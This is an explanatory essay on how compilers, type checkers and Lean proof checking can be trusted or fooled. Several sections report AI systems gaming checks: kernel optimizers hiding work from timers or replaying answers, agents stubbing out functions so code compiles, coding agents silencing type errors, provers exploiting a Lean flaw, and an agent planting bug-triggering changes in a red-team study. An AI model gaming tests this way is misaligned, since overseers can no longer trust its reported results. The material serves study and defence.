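Most known miscompilations rarely affect anyone. Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026), in *Proving the Wrong Program*, tested how far this depends on nobody trying to trigger them. They studied zero-knowledge virtual machines, which run a program and produce a short proof that it ran correctly. Other people can accept the output without running the program again, which is useful for blockchains. But the proof covers only the compiled program, so if the compiler mistranslates the source code, the machine produces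 a valid proof of the wrong computation.

The researchers gathered 88 known bugs in rustc and LLVM. Many of the LLVM reports included examples only in intermediate code, so the researchers had an AI agent look for Rust programs that triggered the same bugs. It succeeded for 60 of 124 bugs, at a median cost of about $15 an attempt. Of the final 88 bugs, 48 produced wrong output on SP1, one of the two machines in the study.

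They then built 13 programs from 10 popular SP1 projects with and without each of those 48 bugs. Of the 552 pairs that compiled, 447 were byte-for-byte identical, so the bug could not have affected them on any input. Another 9 differed only in layout. The remaining 96 pairs contained different code but gave the same output on every input the researchers tried. This is weaker evidence that the bugs had no effect, since some programs had only a handful of inputs.

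Next, the researchers had an agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol act as a dishonest contributor to 20 projects. The agent had to write a small change that looked like an ordinary improvement, preserved the meaning of the source code, and triggered the compiler bug. It succeeded for 12 of the 366 combinations of project and bug that it tried, across 11 of the 20 projects. The median cost was about $40 a project.

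In four of the 12 cases the program gave a wrong result. One program was an Ethereum client, which checks transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, and it rejected a valid block. Another was an image editor that would have certified that a photograph had been darkened when it had not. In the other eight cases the program failed on valid input, so nobody could produce a proof for it. Neither reading the source code nor formally proving it correct would reveal the trick, because the source was correct.

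The agent worked with compilers that the researchers had built to contain each bug, so a success does not mean that the project's released program was vulnerable. Seven of the eight failures came from a single LLVM bug, and the agent could read reports of its earlier successes. However, the toolchain supplied with one version of SP1 contained the bug behind the darkened photograph, and a real attacker could spend far more than $40 or use an unreported bug. Tan and colleagues recommend that such projects treat the compiler as part of their trusted core and track its known bugs.

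The experiment is also relevant to LLVM's exception for miscompilations. The security group judges whether a bug makes programs easier to exploit, but that may depend on code that someone adds after the group decides.

### AI optimizers and the clock

Some AI systems now do a job similar to an optimizer's. They rewrite GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, and keep the fastest version that passes a correctness test. Several have learned to cheat the speed tests, which start a timer, run the program and stop the timer. A graphics processor can work on several queues of tasks at once, so a program that puts its work on a queue the timer does not measure appears to finish almost immediately.

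*CUDA-L1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to produce such programs, and 82 of the first 250 (33%) exploited this loophole. The apparent speedup was 18-fold. The programs still passed the later correctness check because the delayed work had finished by the time the check used the answer.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports a wider range of tricks. Its researchers rejected 589 submissions from AI agents, or 14.5% of the total. Of these, 259 did their arithmetic at lower precision than the task required, then converted the answer back to the required precision. Another 134 replaced the timing functions with versions that reported shorter times, and 100 hid work from the timer. Another 67 saved the right answers during the correctness check and replayed them during the timed run. These tricks exploit the measurement and do not need a fault in the compiler.

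As one defence, *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs the timer and the accuracy check in separate processes, so the generated code cannot alter them. It also runs each GPU program in a setting close to its real use, where any work the program postpones still has to be done.

### Faults beneath verified code

Even a program with a complete proof runs on top of other software. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, and its compiled code relies on a runtime written in C++. The proofs about lean-zip, the compression program that a Claude agent fuzzed for a weekend, did not cover that runtime. One of the main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original.

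That theorem held in 105 million tests, and the verified code showed no memory errors. The serious fault the agent found was in how the runtime reserves memory. For an extremely large request, the size calculation overflowed to a tiny number, so the runtime reserved far too little space and the program could write past the end of it. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. Nobody had written theorems about the archive code that crashed, and the researcher compared this with CompCert, where the errors were also outside the verified part.

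In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits was using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review when it found a fault in Lean that could affect proofs themselves. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that, for certain extreme inputs, the compiled version of one of Lean's functions for cutting up text gave a different answer from the logical definition, which Lean uses in proofs.

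Normally this would just be a bug in a running program. But Lean has a feature that lets a proof skip the usual checking and use the result of compiled code as a step, which saves time on long calculations. The researchers combined the two answers to prove that an empty piece of text was equal to a non-empty one. Anything follows from a contradiction, so they used this one to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

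The fault was not in Lean's proof kernel. A proof that uses the escape hatch adds the compiler to its trusted core, and Lean records this as an extra assumption. Anyone who listed the false proof's assumptions in Lean would have seen it. Lean's developers merged a fix for the related memory problem about three hours after the report. They removed the disagreement between the two versions five days after the report.

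## Type checkers in programming languages

A type describes a kind of value, such as a number or a piece of text, and the operations that make sense for it. A type checker works out the type of each expression in a program without running it. It starts from the types the programmer wrote and applies a fixed rule for each construct in the language. For example, multiplying two numbers gives a number, but no rule covers multiplying a number by a piece of text, so the checker reports an error.

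If a type checker is sound, any value an expression produces has the type the checker assigned to that expression. To guarantee this, the checker rejects some programs that would have run without trouble. For example, it usually cannot determine that a faulty line is in a branch that never runs. The guarantee also covers only types, so a function that should calculate a tax bill but always returns zero can still pass the check.

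A program can pass a type checker and still fail with a type error for three reasons. The language's designers may have deliberately left a gap in the rules because closing it would have too many drawbacks. The programmer may have used an escape hatch. Finally, the checker or its rules may contain a mistake.

### TypeScript and Python

TypeScript adds types to JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Its compiler checks the types, removes them, and produces ordinary JavaScript. In their list of design goals, TypeScript's designers name a sound type system as something they do not aim for, and say they prefer "a balance between correctness and productivity". They wanted to support all the JavaScript that people had already written. As TypeScript's *Soundness* explains, they therefore leaned towards simplicity and usability. The compiler accepts this program, even with its "strict"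 option on:

```ts
const names: string[] = ["Ada", "Grace"];
const items: (string | number)[] = names;
items.push(42);
for (const n of names) console.log(n.toUpperCase());
```

The first line creates a list of texts. The second gives the same list another name and a looser type that allows both texts and numbers. Adding 42 is legal under the looser type, so the list called `names` now contains a number. The last line prints the two names in capitals and then stops with an error, because the operation that capitalizes text does not exist for numbers.

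A sound checker could reject the second line. But programmers often pass a list of texts to a function that only reads from a list that may contain texts or numbers. This is harmless, and they would not want an error each time. Rastogi, Swamy and colleagues (2014), in *Safe & Efficient Gradual Typing for TypeScript*, built a sound version of the language. It has stricter rules, and its compiler adds some checks that run when the program does.

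TypeScript also lets programmers bypass its checks in several ways. A value of type `any` is exempt from checking, so a programmer can do anything with it and pass it anywhere. A type assertion such as `data as Invoice` tells the compiler to treat a value as an invoice, and nothing checks this when the program runs. An exclamation mark after an expression asserts that it is not null.

Human programmers often use `any`. In *To Type or Not to Type?*, Bogner and Merkel (2022) counted 79,735 uses in 305 TypeScript projects, or about one for every 100 lines of code. Projects that used it more tended to have more code smells, which are signs of poor design, but the correlation was weak (0.26). The study found no significant link between the use of `any` and the share of changes that fixed bugs.

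Python's type checkers are optional. A programmer can annotate a function with types, but Python does not enforce them when the program runs. Checkers such as Mypy are separate programs, and by default Mypy skips the body of any function without annotations. Python has its own `Any`, and its `cast` function changes the type the checker uses for a value without changing the value itself.

Annotations can go out of date unnoticed because the program runs the same way whether they are right or wrong. *Automating Just-In-Time Python Type Annotation Updating* (2026) describes a tool that updates them. The researchers sent projects corrections for 25 outdated annotations, and the projects' developers merged 72% of the corrections without changes. One developer explained that the project had extended a function to accept lists of text and forgotten to update its types.

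### Rust and its unsafe blocks

Rust's designers do aim for soundness. Their central promise is that a program written in safe Rust, roughly Rust without the keyword `unsafe`, cannot cause undefined behaviour. Every value has one owner, which frees its memory. Other code can borrow a reference to the value, and the compiler's borrow checker ensures that no reference outlives the value it points to. A program that reads memory after freeing it should therefore not compile.

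Some programs need operations that these rules forbid, such as calling a library written in C. A programmer can put these operations in an `unsafe` block, where the compiler does not check them. If the programmer presents the surrounding function as safe, it must be safe for every argument that type-checks, in any order of calls. The trusted core of a Rust program therefore includes the `unsafe` blocks in all the libraries it uses.

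AI agents have found many mistakes in that code. Momeu and Sen (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, studied bindings, which are Rust libraries that wrap C or C++ libraries. In one binding for secure remote connections, a function returned text from a buffer that the C code freed on the next call. The function's type didn't express this, so the borrow checker allowed a program to call the function twice and then read the first text after it had been freed.

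Agents audited 19 widely used Rust libraries, mostly bindings of this kind, and found 213 bugs that caused undefined behaviour, at a median cost of less than $50 an audit. They found another 11 in the Linux kernel's Rust code. By publication, the researchers had reported 78 findings, and maintainers had fixed 24.

False alarms were rare in a controlled test on one binding. The agents filed 838 findings, many of them repeats, and an AI judge rated only one false. But maintainers could not have used many of the findings as filed, because some offered only an argument and others combined several faults. At most 51% met the researchers' rules for a usable report when the agents had no instructions about evidence, compared with at least 74% when they did.

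These were bugs in libraries, but Rust's type checker also has holes. The best known has been in the project's issue tracker since 2015. Two language features interact so that the compiler can accept a reference that outlives its value. A joke package, cve-rs, uses this hole to demonstrate buffer overflows and other memory errors without a single `unsafe` block. RustSec's *cve-rs introduces memory vulnerabilities in safe Rust* (2025), an advisory in a database of problems with Rust packages, warns against ever using the package.

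The holes remain because simple fixes would also reject a lot of valid code. The Rust Project's *Project Zero*, a plan for 2026 and beyond, aims to fix every known hole, "however obscure". Much of the work has to wait for a new version of the part of the compiler that determines which operations a type supports. According to the plan, these bugs have rarely if ever affected programs in real use, but if they remain, someone will probably use one of them in an attack.

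Nobody should rely on Rust's type system to contain hostile code. The Rust Project's *Security policy* assumes that source code and all the libraries it uses are "fully trusted, reviewed and contain no malicious code". The security team decides case by case whether to treat a soundness bug as a vulnerability. In a comment that the Rust community picked as its *TWiR quote of the week*, a forum user wrote that Rust's checks are very good at limiting accidents but are "not a sandbox system". Even a perfect compiler would not change this, since a malicious package could use a soundness bug in any library.

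### An unsound type system that nobody noticed

Java's type system was meant to be sound, and researchers had published soundness proofs for several simplified versions of it. In *Java and Scala's Type Systems are Unsound*, Amin and Tate (2016) showed that it had been unsound since Java 5 introduced generics 12 years earlier. Generics let a programmer write one kind of list that works for any kind of item. Scala, a related language released in the same year as Java 5, had a similar flaw. Amin and Tate wrote short programs that could turn a value of any type into any other type, such as an integer into text, without a cast.

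Java lets a programmer define a type with a condition attached. Suppose a type called `Proof<A, B>` is valid only if every B is also an A. A value of this type is then evidence that the condition is true, and the compiler relies on it. The programmer declares a `Proof` in which A is text and B is some unknown type that includes all integers. The compiler infers that every integer belongs to B and that everything in B is text, so it concludes that every integer is text.

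This would be harmless if the program had to supply a real value as evidence, because nobody can create one. But in Java null is a valid value for every object type, so the program can supply null instead. The compiler then accepts an integer as text.

An honest programmer has no reason to declare a type with contradictory conditions, and even less reason to use null as a value of that type and pass it on. Java's compiler removes generics from the finished program and inserts casts, which the Java virtual machine checks as the program runs. Amin and Tate's integer therefore caused a familiar error message about a failed cast, and anyone who produced it by accident would probably not have recognised a flaw in the type system. Two other compilers rejected the first example, but only because they considered the conditions in a different order, and they accepted a variation of it.

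Researchers missed the flaw because their simplified versions of Java left out null, which seemed uninteresting. Somebody had found the flaw in Scala in 2008, but Scala's developers put off fixing it and nobody recognised its wider importance. Amin and Tate found their examples by looking at a soundness proof for a small model of Scala and identifying a step that failed once null was allowed. Someone searching for flaws can use other proofs the same way, because a proof shows exactly which assumptions the guarantee needs.

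### Java's bytecode verifier

A second type checker, in the Java virtual machine, had to handle hostile programs from the start. The virtual machine runs bytecode, a language of simple instructions that a compiler normally produces but anyone can write by hand. In the mid-1990s, web browsers began to download applets, small Java programs embedded in web pages, and run them on the visitor's computer. An applet's author could be malicious and could bypass Java's compiler.

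Java's bytecode verifier examined each applet before it ran. It checked that every instruction would receive values of the right type, that jumps led to real instructions, and that no code treated a number as a memory address. Other protections depended on these checks. One was the Security Manager, which controlled access to files and the network. An applet that could invent memory addresses could have changed the Security Manager's data.

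Bytecode is much simpler than Java and has no generics, so the flaw Amin and Tate found does not make the virtual machine unsound. If someone removed the casts from their compiled program, the verifier would reject any instruction that used the integer as text. In later versions of Java, the compiler records the types it expects at points where paths through the code meet, so the verifier only has to confirm them.

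The verifier had bugs too. In 1996 researchers at Princeton found one that let an applet run any code on the visitor's machine. But Java's makers treated such a bug as a security vulnerability and fixed it, while Rust's developers make no general promise to do the same for bugs in their type checker.

### Coding agents and escape hatches

A coding agent whose program must pass a type checker can correct an error or silence it with an escape hatch. There is little evidence about how often agents silence errors.

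The most direct comparison is in *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Hassan and Hindle, 2026). The researchers started with about 38,700 pull requests (proposed code changes) to TypeScript projects. They used text searches and then a language model to select the ones mainly about types, which left 545 from agents and 269 from people.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
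| Average number of `any` types added | 2.16 | 0.24 |
| Accepted | 45.8% | 25.3% |
| Rejected | 42.6% | 2.6% |
| Neither | 11.6% | 72.1% |

Agents added nine times as many `any` types per pull request and also used more type assertions and exclamation marks. Among the agents, Cursor added about 2.5 `any` types for each one it removed, while GitHub Copilot tended to remove more than it added.

The ninefold difference equals only about a third of a standard deviation. That puts the standard deviation at about six additions, so a few pull requests with a great many additions probably account for much of the gap. The researchers counted additions per pull request, so agents would also score higher if they wrote more code in each one. They did not check whether an agent added `any` in response to an error. Their conclusion that agents put successful compilation ahead of sound types is therefore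 plausible but unproven. They collected the data in October 2025, and newer agents may behave differently.

Projects accepted agents' changes more often than people's, which surprised Lee and colleagues, but most of the human pull requests had been neither accepted nor rejected. Among those with a decision, projects accepted 91% of the human ones and 52% of the agents', so the figures are not evidence that reviewers were more lenient with agents.

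For Rust, *AdaTrans* (2026) reports that language models often turn to `unsafe` blocks or raw pointers when the borrow checker rejects their code, but gives no rate. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one large project in more detail. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude agents to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig into Rust. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also owns Bun. Sixty-four agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors. When asked to get all the code to compile, they began replacing functions that had errors with stubs, which compile but do none of the functions' work.

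The type checker was right to accept the stubs, since a stub can have exactly the right type. The instruction had asked only for code that compiled. The agents also wrote long comments defending their workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. Both habits stopped within a few hours.

Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI system generated before the new version's release, counted 13,365 uses of `unsafe` and estimated that about 9,300 could become safe code. Two thirds of the uses came from performance needs, the structure of the original Zig code, and calls to C and C++ libraries, so the count does not measure how often agents silenced the borrow checker. The audit also found functions presented as safe that could cause undefined behaviour.

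Agents can also use an escape hatch openly. *AgenticTyper* (2026) describes a system that adds types to old JavaScript projects. If an agent cannot fix a type error without changing what the program does, it adds a comment that suppresses the error and explains why. If the error looks like a real bug, the comment marks it for a person to review. The compiler removes types from its output, so adding them should not change the compiled JavaScript. After each edit, a script compares that JavaScript with the original and alerts the agent to any difference.

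### The case for unsound checkers

An unsound checker can still find many honest mistakes, such as a misspelled name, a missing argument or a forgotten null, in seconds and before anyone runs the program. Lee and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Lars Fischer and Stefan Hanenberg as evidence that TypeScript helps programmers finish tasks faster and identify errors. With `any`, a team can also add types to a large JavaScript program one file at a time, whereas a sound checker might require them to rewrite much of it first. This trade-off suits careless users, because few honest mistakes happen to occur where the checker is unsound.

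A type checker that misses some errors is still useful to an agent that corrects the ones it finds. Suppose the agent's first draft contains 20 type errors and the checker finds 19. If the agent fixes all 19, one error remains. If it fixes 14 and silences the other five with `any`, six remain, but the checker reports no errors in either case.

A project's owner can automate part of the search for escape hatches. ESLint, the tool that Bogner and Merkel used for their count, can reject new uses of `any`. One line in a Rust package forbids `unsafe` in the package's own code, though not in the libraries it uses. Gaps that the designers left on purpose are harder to find this way. Such a search would miss the TypeScript program with the list of names because it contains no assertion, no `any` and no suppression comment.

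## Proof assistants: what an accepted proof establishes

Lean checks a mathematical proof much as a compiler checks types. It treats each statement as a type and a proof of the statement as a value of that type. To check the proof, Lean works out the value's type and compares it with the statement.

People increasingly rely on this check for proofs that nobody will read. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and is about 500,000 lines long. In 2026, Anthropic's AI systems wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

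### From a written proof to a checked term

Here is a proof that if a and b are both true, then b and a are both true:

```lean
theorem swap (a b : Prop) : a ∧ b → b ∧ a := by
  intro h          -- assume "a and b", and call its proof h
  constructor      -- split the goal into b and a
  · exact h.right  -- the second half of h proves b
  · exact h.left   -- the first half of h proves a
```

Lean's parser first breaks the text into symbols and expands any special notation. The elaborator then fills in details that the writer left out, such as the types of symbols, and produces a fully explicit statement. Next, Lean runs the lines after `by`. Each uses a tactic, a small program that works on the remaining goals and builds part of the proof. Together they produce a single expression, or term:

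```lean
fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

This function takes a proof of "a and b" and returns its two halves in the opposite order. The proof kernel receives the statement and the term, and determines that `h.right` proves b and `h.left` proves a. The pair therefore proves "b and a", so the whole function has the type the statement requires. Lean then adds the theorem to its environment, the store of everything that later proofs may use.

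The tactics don't have to be correct, because the kernel rejects any bad term, whether it comes from a buggy tactic or a language model. *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026) lists the parser, elaborator, tactics and compiler among Lean's many parts, alongside a small trusted kernel. But the parser and elaborator determine which statement the kernel receives, so a person who reads only the source text relies on them to translate it correctly.

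A writer can leave a gap in a proof with the word `sorry`, and Lean records the gap as an axiom, a statement it accepts without proof. Users can also declare their own axioms. Lean's manual warns that the system cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the others, and an inconsistent one makes every statement provable.

### Keeping the proof or guarding the theorem

Lean can export the finished term so that another program can recheck it. This design follows the de Bruijn criterion, named after the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn. A proof assistant meets the criterion if it produces complete proofs that a small, independent program can check. *Lean4Lean* (2026) describes one such program for Lean. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel.

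In the 1970s Robin Milner and his colleagues built LCF, a system with a type called "theorem" and a few functions that could create values of it, each implementing one rule of logic. One function might take the theorems "a" and "a implies b" and return the theorem "b". Other code could call these functions in any order, but the programming language's type checker stopped it from making a theorem any other way. The system did not need to store the proof, which saved scarce memory. HOL Light and Isabelle, two later proof assistants, still use this design.

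Both designs protect a careless user well, but the trusted core of an LCF-style system includes the type checker and runtime of its programming language. Someone who found a hole in these, like the one Amin and Tate found in Java, might be able to forge a theorem, and there may be no stored proof to recheck. Anyone who doubts a stored proof can recheck it on another computer with a checker that somebody else wrote, but complete proofs can be very large.

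### Honest and malicious proofs

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs from malicious ones. An honest proof and the tactics it uses may contain mistakes, but its writer wants a valid proof. Malicious code "goes out of its way to trick or mislead the user", exploits bugs or compromises the computer. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category.

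That classification is a precaution and does not depend on what the AI system intends. A model that keeps trying until Lean accepts something may stumble on the same flaws that a malicious person would look for. The manual describes four checks, each stricter than the last.

| Check | What it adds | What it still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double ticks in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of this theorem with no gap of its own | Earlier theorems have no gaps, and nobody has added a false axiom |
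| List of axioms | Finds gaps and added axioms in everything the theorem depends on | The authors of imported libraries are honest |
| lean4checker | Catches theorems that code slipped into the environment without the kernel's approval | Compiled proof files are well formed, and no code has tampered with the computer or the reading of the statement |
| comparator | Compares the statement with a trusted copy and checks the proof outside the reach of the submitter's code | The trusted copy has the intended meaning, the sandbox holds, and comparator itself works |

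The ticks can appear next to a theorem even if its proof relies on another theorem whose proof is unfinished. The second check catches this because the gap appears in the list of axioms. For a normal mathematical proof, the list should contain at most three standard axioms, including the axiom of choice. It also shows whether a proof uses the result of compiled code as a step. Trail of Bits combined this shortcut with a fault in compiled code.

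lean4checker reads the compiled files that Lean saves when it builds a project and passes the theorems in them through the kernel again. But building a project can run any code that its authors put there. The manual warns that a determined attacker could compromise the computer at this stage, after which no further check on it would mean anything.

Comparator therefore begins with a separate challenge file, in which a trusted person states the theorem and leaves the proof blank. The submitter supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the tool builds each file in a sandbox and exports the result in a simple format. It then compares the two statements, including every definition they use, checks the axioms, and runs the proof through the kernel to verify it. The user must not have compiled the solution elsewhere on the computer first, because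 the solution's code could have changed the challenge file.

Comparator used only the official kernel when an earlier edition of *The Lean Language Reference* described it. It can now use several, and a bug has to affect all of them to let a false proof through. Lean has shipped four additional kernels since October 2026. That month, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) noted that AI agents were very effective at finding faults in software, including the official kernel.

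The manual says that comparator should only be necessary in high-risk cases, such as proof competitions with large prizes and "unaligned AI". But it also recommends comparator whenever a proof might be malicious, which by its own definition includes every AI-generated proof that nobody has reviewed, so high-risk cases are becoming common. Lean's public leaderboard for AI-written formalizations already runs comparator on submitted solutions.

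Comparator also lets a challenge leave a definition blank for the solver to fill in. In an example from its documentation, a challenge is meant to settle whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and the solver must supply a statement and prove that it is equivalent to the hypothesis. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a solver can supply the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself. This passes every automatic check, so the documentation requires a second verifier, possibly a person, for challenges of this kind.

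### The DeepSeek-Prover case

In spring 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published results for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model it had trained to write Lean proofs. Lean users soon found that at least three of the proofs were invalid. One was for a problem in miniF2F, a set of mostly competition problems, and two were for problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics contest.

Each proof relied on a tactic that searches the library for useful theorems. People use it while working on a proof, and if they leave it in, Lean normally warns that the proof has a gap. Under certain conditions, an old version of Lean gave no warning, and it never sent the proof to the kernel or added the theorem to the environment. DeepSeek's checking program detected no error, so it counted the theorem as proved.

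The fault was in Lean's front end, which processes the text, and not in the kernel. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, reviews the checks DeepSeek could have run. Building the project would not have revealed the problem. Running lean4checker alone would not have revealed it either, because the theorem was absent from the files lean4checker reads. Listing the theorem's axioms, a simpler check, would have worked because Lean would have reported an error saying that no such theorem existed. A stricter check can miss what a simpler one finds, so it makes sense to run them all.

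Rute expected the score on miniF2F to fall by less than one percentage point. The effect on comparisons between models may have been larger. DeepSeek's small model had beaten the company's much larger one on certain problems, and *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the small model may have learned to exploit the flaw.

This could happen without anyone intending it, because the training procedure rewarded accepted proofs and some accepted proofs used the flaw. The pseudonymous Lean user GasStationManager argued in *A more robust RL pipeline?* (2025) that such training encourages models to break the proof checker, and that nobody would be notified when they did. Rute replied that a small amount of heavily inspected code and a few standard checks would prevent most such problems. He also thought the model might have regarded the step as legitimate reasoning.

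GasStationManager then gave the false miniF2F proof to two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, neither of which had access to Lean. Both identified the line with the gap, but both also rejected a valid proof of another problem because they could not follow some of its steps. They did better on a few other proofs. Such models could flag suspicious proofs, but they would be a poor replacement for the kernel.

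Lean's developers fixed the fault, but it still affects researchers who use an old version. In August 2026, *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* reported another proof from the small DeepSeek model that relied on the same fault. The researchers' server had searched the text for the word `sorry` and found nothing, but a list of the theorem's axioms revealed the gap.

### Compiled proof files as hostile input

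In January 2026 a Lean user published a file containing a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, only a few lines long, that passed both lean4checker and SafeVerify, a checker from the Lean community. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) used code that runs during a build to create a malformed value that never appears in ordinary proofs. The kernel returned contradictory results when checking this value.

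Both checkers loaded Lean's compiled proof files directly into memory, so the malformed value survived. Comparator writes the proof out in a simple format and reads it back, which turned the value into an ordinary number, so it rejected the false proof.

Henrik Böving, one of comparator's developers, explained in the discussion that everyday Lean takes shortcuts for speed because it "assumes its user is kind and well intended". The kernel relies on other code to build every piece of a proof in the normal way, and does not check each one. The LCF design similarly relies on the programming language to keep out badly made theorems. Böving doubted that anyone could fully repair such weaknesses in everyday Lean, and thought a checker for untrusted proofs should treat even the compiled files as malicious. He suspected that Rocq, another proof assistant, had similar weaknesses.

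SafeVerify's maintainer blocked this particular trick within six hours. Comparator's rule is more general, since it avoids loading compiled proof files at all.

Another participant, Vlad Tsyrklevich, asked why most users should care. He could see why AI companies would worry about forged proofs, but he was more concerned that opening someone else's proof in an editor would run their code on his computer. Böving answered that comparator was meant for automated competitions and for settling public claims that someone had broken Lean. He agreed that editors needed protection too, and thought they might eventually get a sandbox. Tsyrklevich's question was reasonable among people who want valid proofs, but a company that trains a model on a great many attempts and rewards whatever passes has a clear reason to care about forged ones.

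### True theorems with the wrong meaning

Even if every check passes, a theorem may mean something other than its author intended. For example, suppose we want to study the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, and call it s:

```lean
def NotASum : Set ℕ := {n | ∀ a b : ℕ, a + b ≠ n}

noncomputable def s : ℕ := sInf NotASum

theorem s_is_zero : s = 0
```

The first line defines the set of numbers that are not sums, the second defines s as the smallest of them, and the third states that s is 0. In English, the theorem seems to mean that 0 is not the sum of two natural numbers. That is false, because 0 = 0 + 0. Every number n equals n + 0, so the set is empty and has no smallest member. But Mathlib's function for the smallest member has to return a number, and for an empty set it returns 0. The theorem is therefore true, and the kernel is right to accept a proof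 of it. This example is simplified from one in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026).

Lean has other conventions of this kind. Division by zero gives 0, and so does 2 − 3 if both are natural numbers. These conventions save a lot of work for experts, who know when to add a condition, but they can easily change the meaning of a translated problem.

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) searched for such mistakes in five sets of problems used to test AI provers. Across 13 versions of these sets, with about 10,000 problems in total, their programs issued 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases the programs also confirmed a defect, such as a counterexample to the theorem or a set of conditions that could never all hold. The versions overlap, so these figures are not an error rate. The researchers found that defects could make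 a prover's score too high or too low.

The errors that lower a score are easier to notice. One obvious Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. A prover would fail on it, and somebody might ask why. If a mistake makes a problem easier, the prover succeeds and nobody has a reason to look. Such mistakes are therefore likely to be more common among solved problems than among all problems.

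### Buzzard's four questions

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, proposes four questions for anyone who hears that Lean has checked a theorem. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes them all:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

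Programs can do most of the work for the last three, though they may need a large computer. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

A person usually has to answer the first question. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Lean code accompanied 290 of the theorems. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of these cases (13%) the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. Buzzard had no reason to think that the remaining formalizations would fail his tests, but many of them had not yet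 been tested.

### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

A Lean proof can establish exactly the right theorem and still be little evidence that the accompanying written proof is correct. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time under an external force. It published a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found they differed in at least two places.

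One estimate limits how large certain derivatives of a function can get. The paper bounds the first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the Lean version needs m + 5, so it is weaker. The other estimate involves the fluid's pressure, and the Lean version proves a different bound by a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code does not confirm the paper's argument. They do not dispute the theorem, which the Lean proof establishes, or claim that the paper is wrong. Their objection matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to use the paper's stronger estimate in other work still has to check that estimate.

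They also show how such differences can arise. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to turn this argument into a Lean proof that compiled, it used the correct factorization. The Lean proof of the inequality was valid, but anyone who took it as confirmation of the original argument would have been misled.

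### How much a person has to read

The usual reply to these worries is that people only have to read the statement. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, however long its proof is. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* notes that Mathlib includes statements of several famous theorems and conjectures, all checked by the library's maintainers. If someone puts one of these in a challenge file, comparator will confirm that a proof of any length proves exactly that statement.

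This works well as long as the definitions behind the statement are short or familiar. A recent attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. According to Buzzard, the definitions that matter for the theorem's meaning are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. He had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most complicated definitions.

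He thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had proved it. That is good evidence against some errors. If a mistaken definition had removed a group from the list, the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist. If a definition were instead too broad and let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would be weaker but still true.

AI systems can help compare statements with their intended meaning, but they are not yet reliable enough to do it alone. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Other AI systems had done most of the checking that the translations kept the original meaning. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined one of the books and found no accurately translated statements.

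They also prove that no program can decide, for every possible definition, whether the thing it defines exists. This does not prevent anyone from settling a particular case. An author can ask for proofs of simple facts that should follow from a definition, such as the number of elements in a group. In the example of s, asking for a proof that s belongs to `NotASum` would have exposed the problem, because that set is empty.

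## The search for false proofs in Rocq and Lean in 2026

Reading a theorem's statement carefully achieves little if the proof kernel can accept a false proof of it. Researchers usually demonstrate such a flaw by proving False, a statement that should have no proof and that implies every other statement.

People used to find about one flaw a year that allowed a proof of False in Rocq. In March 2026, Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6, with hints from experts, to search for more. About 72 hours of computing produced seven proofs of False in Rocq. The experiment produced none in Lean's official kernel, two in nanoda, a separate Lean kernel written in Rust, and one in lean4lean, a checker written in Lean.

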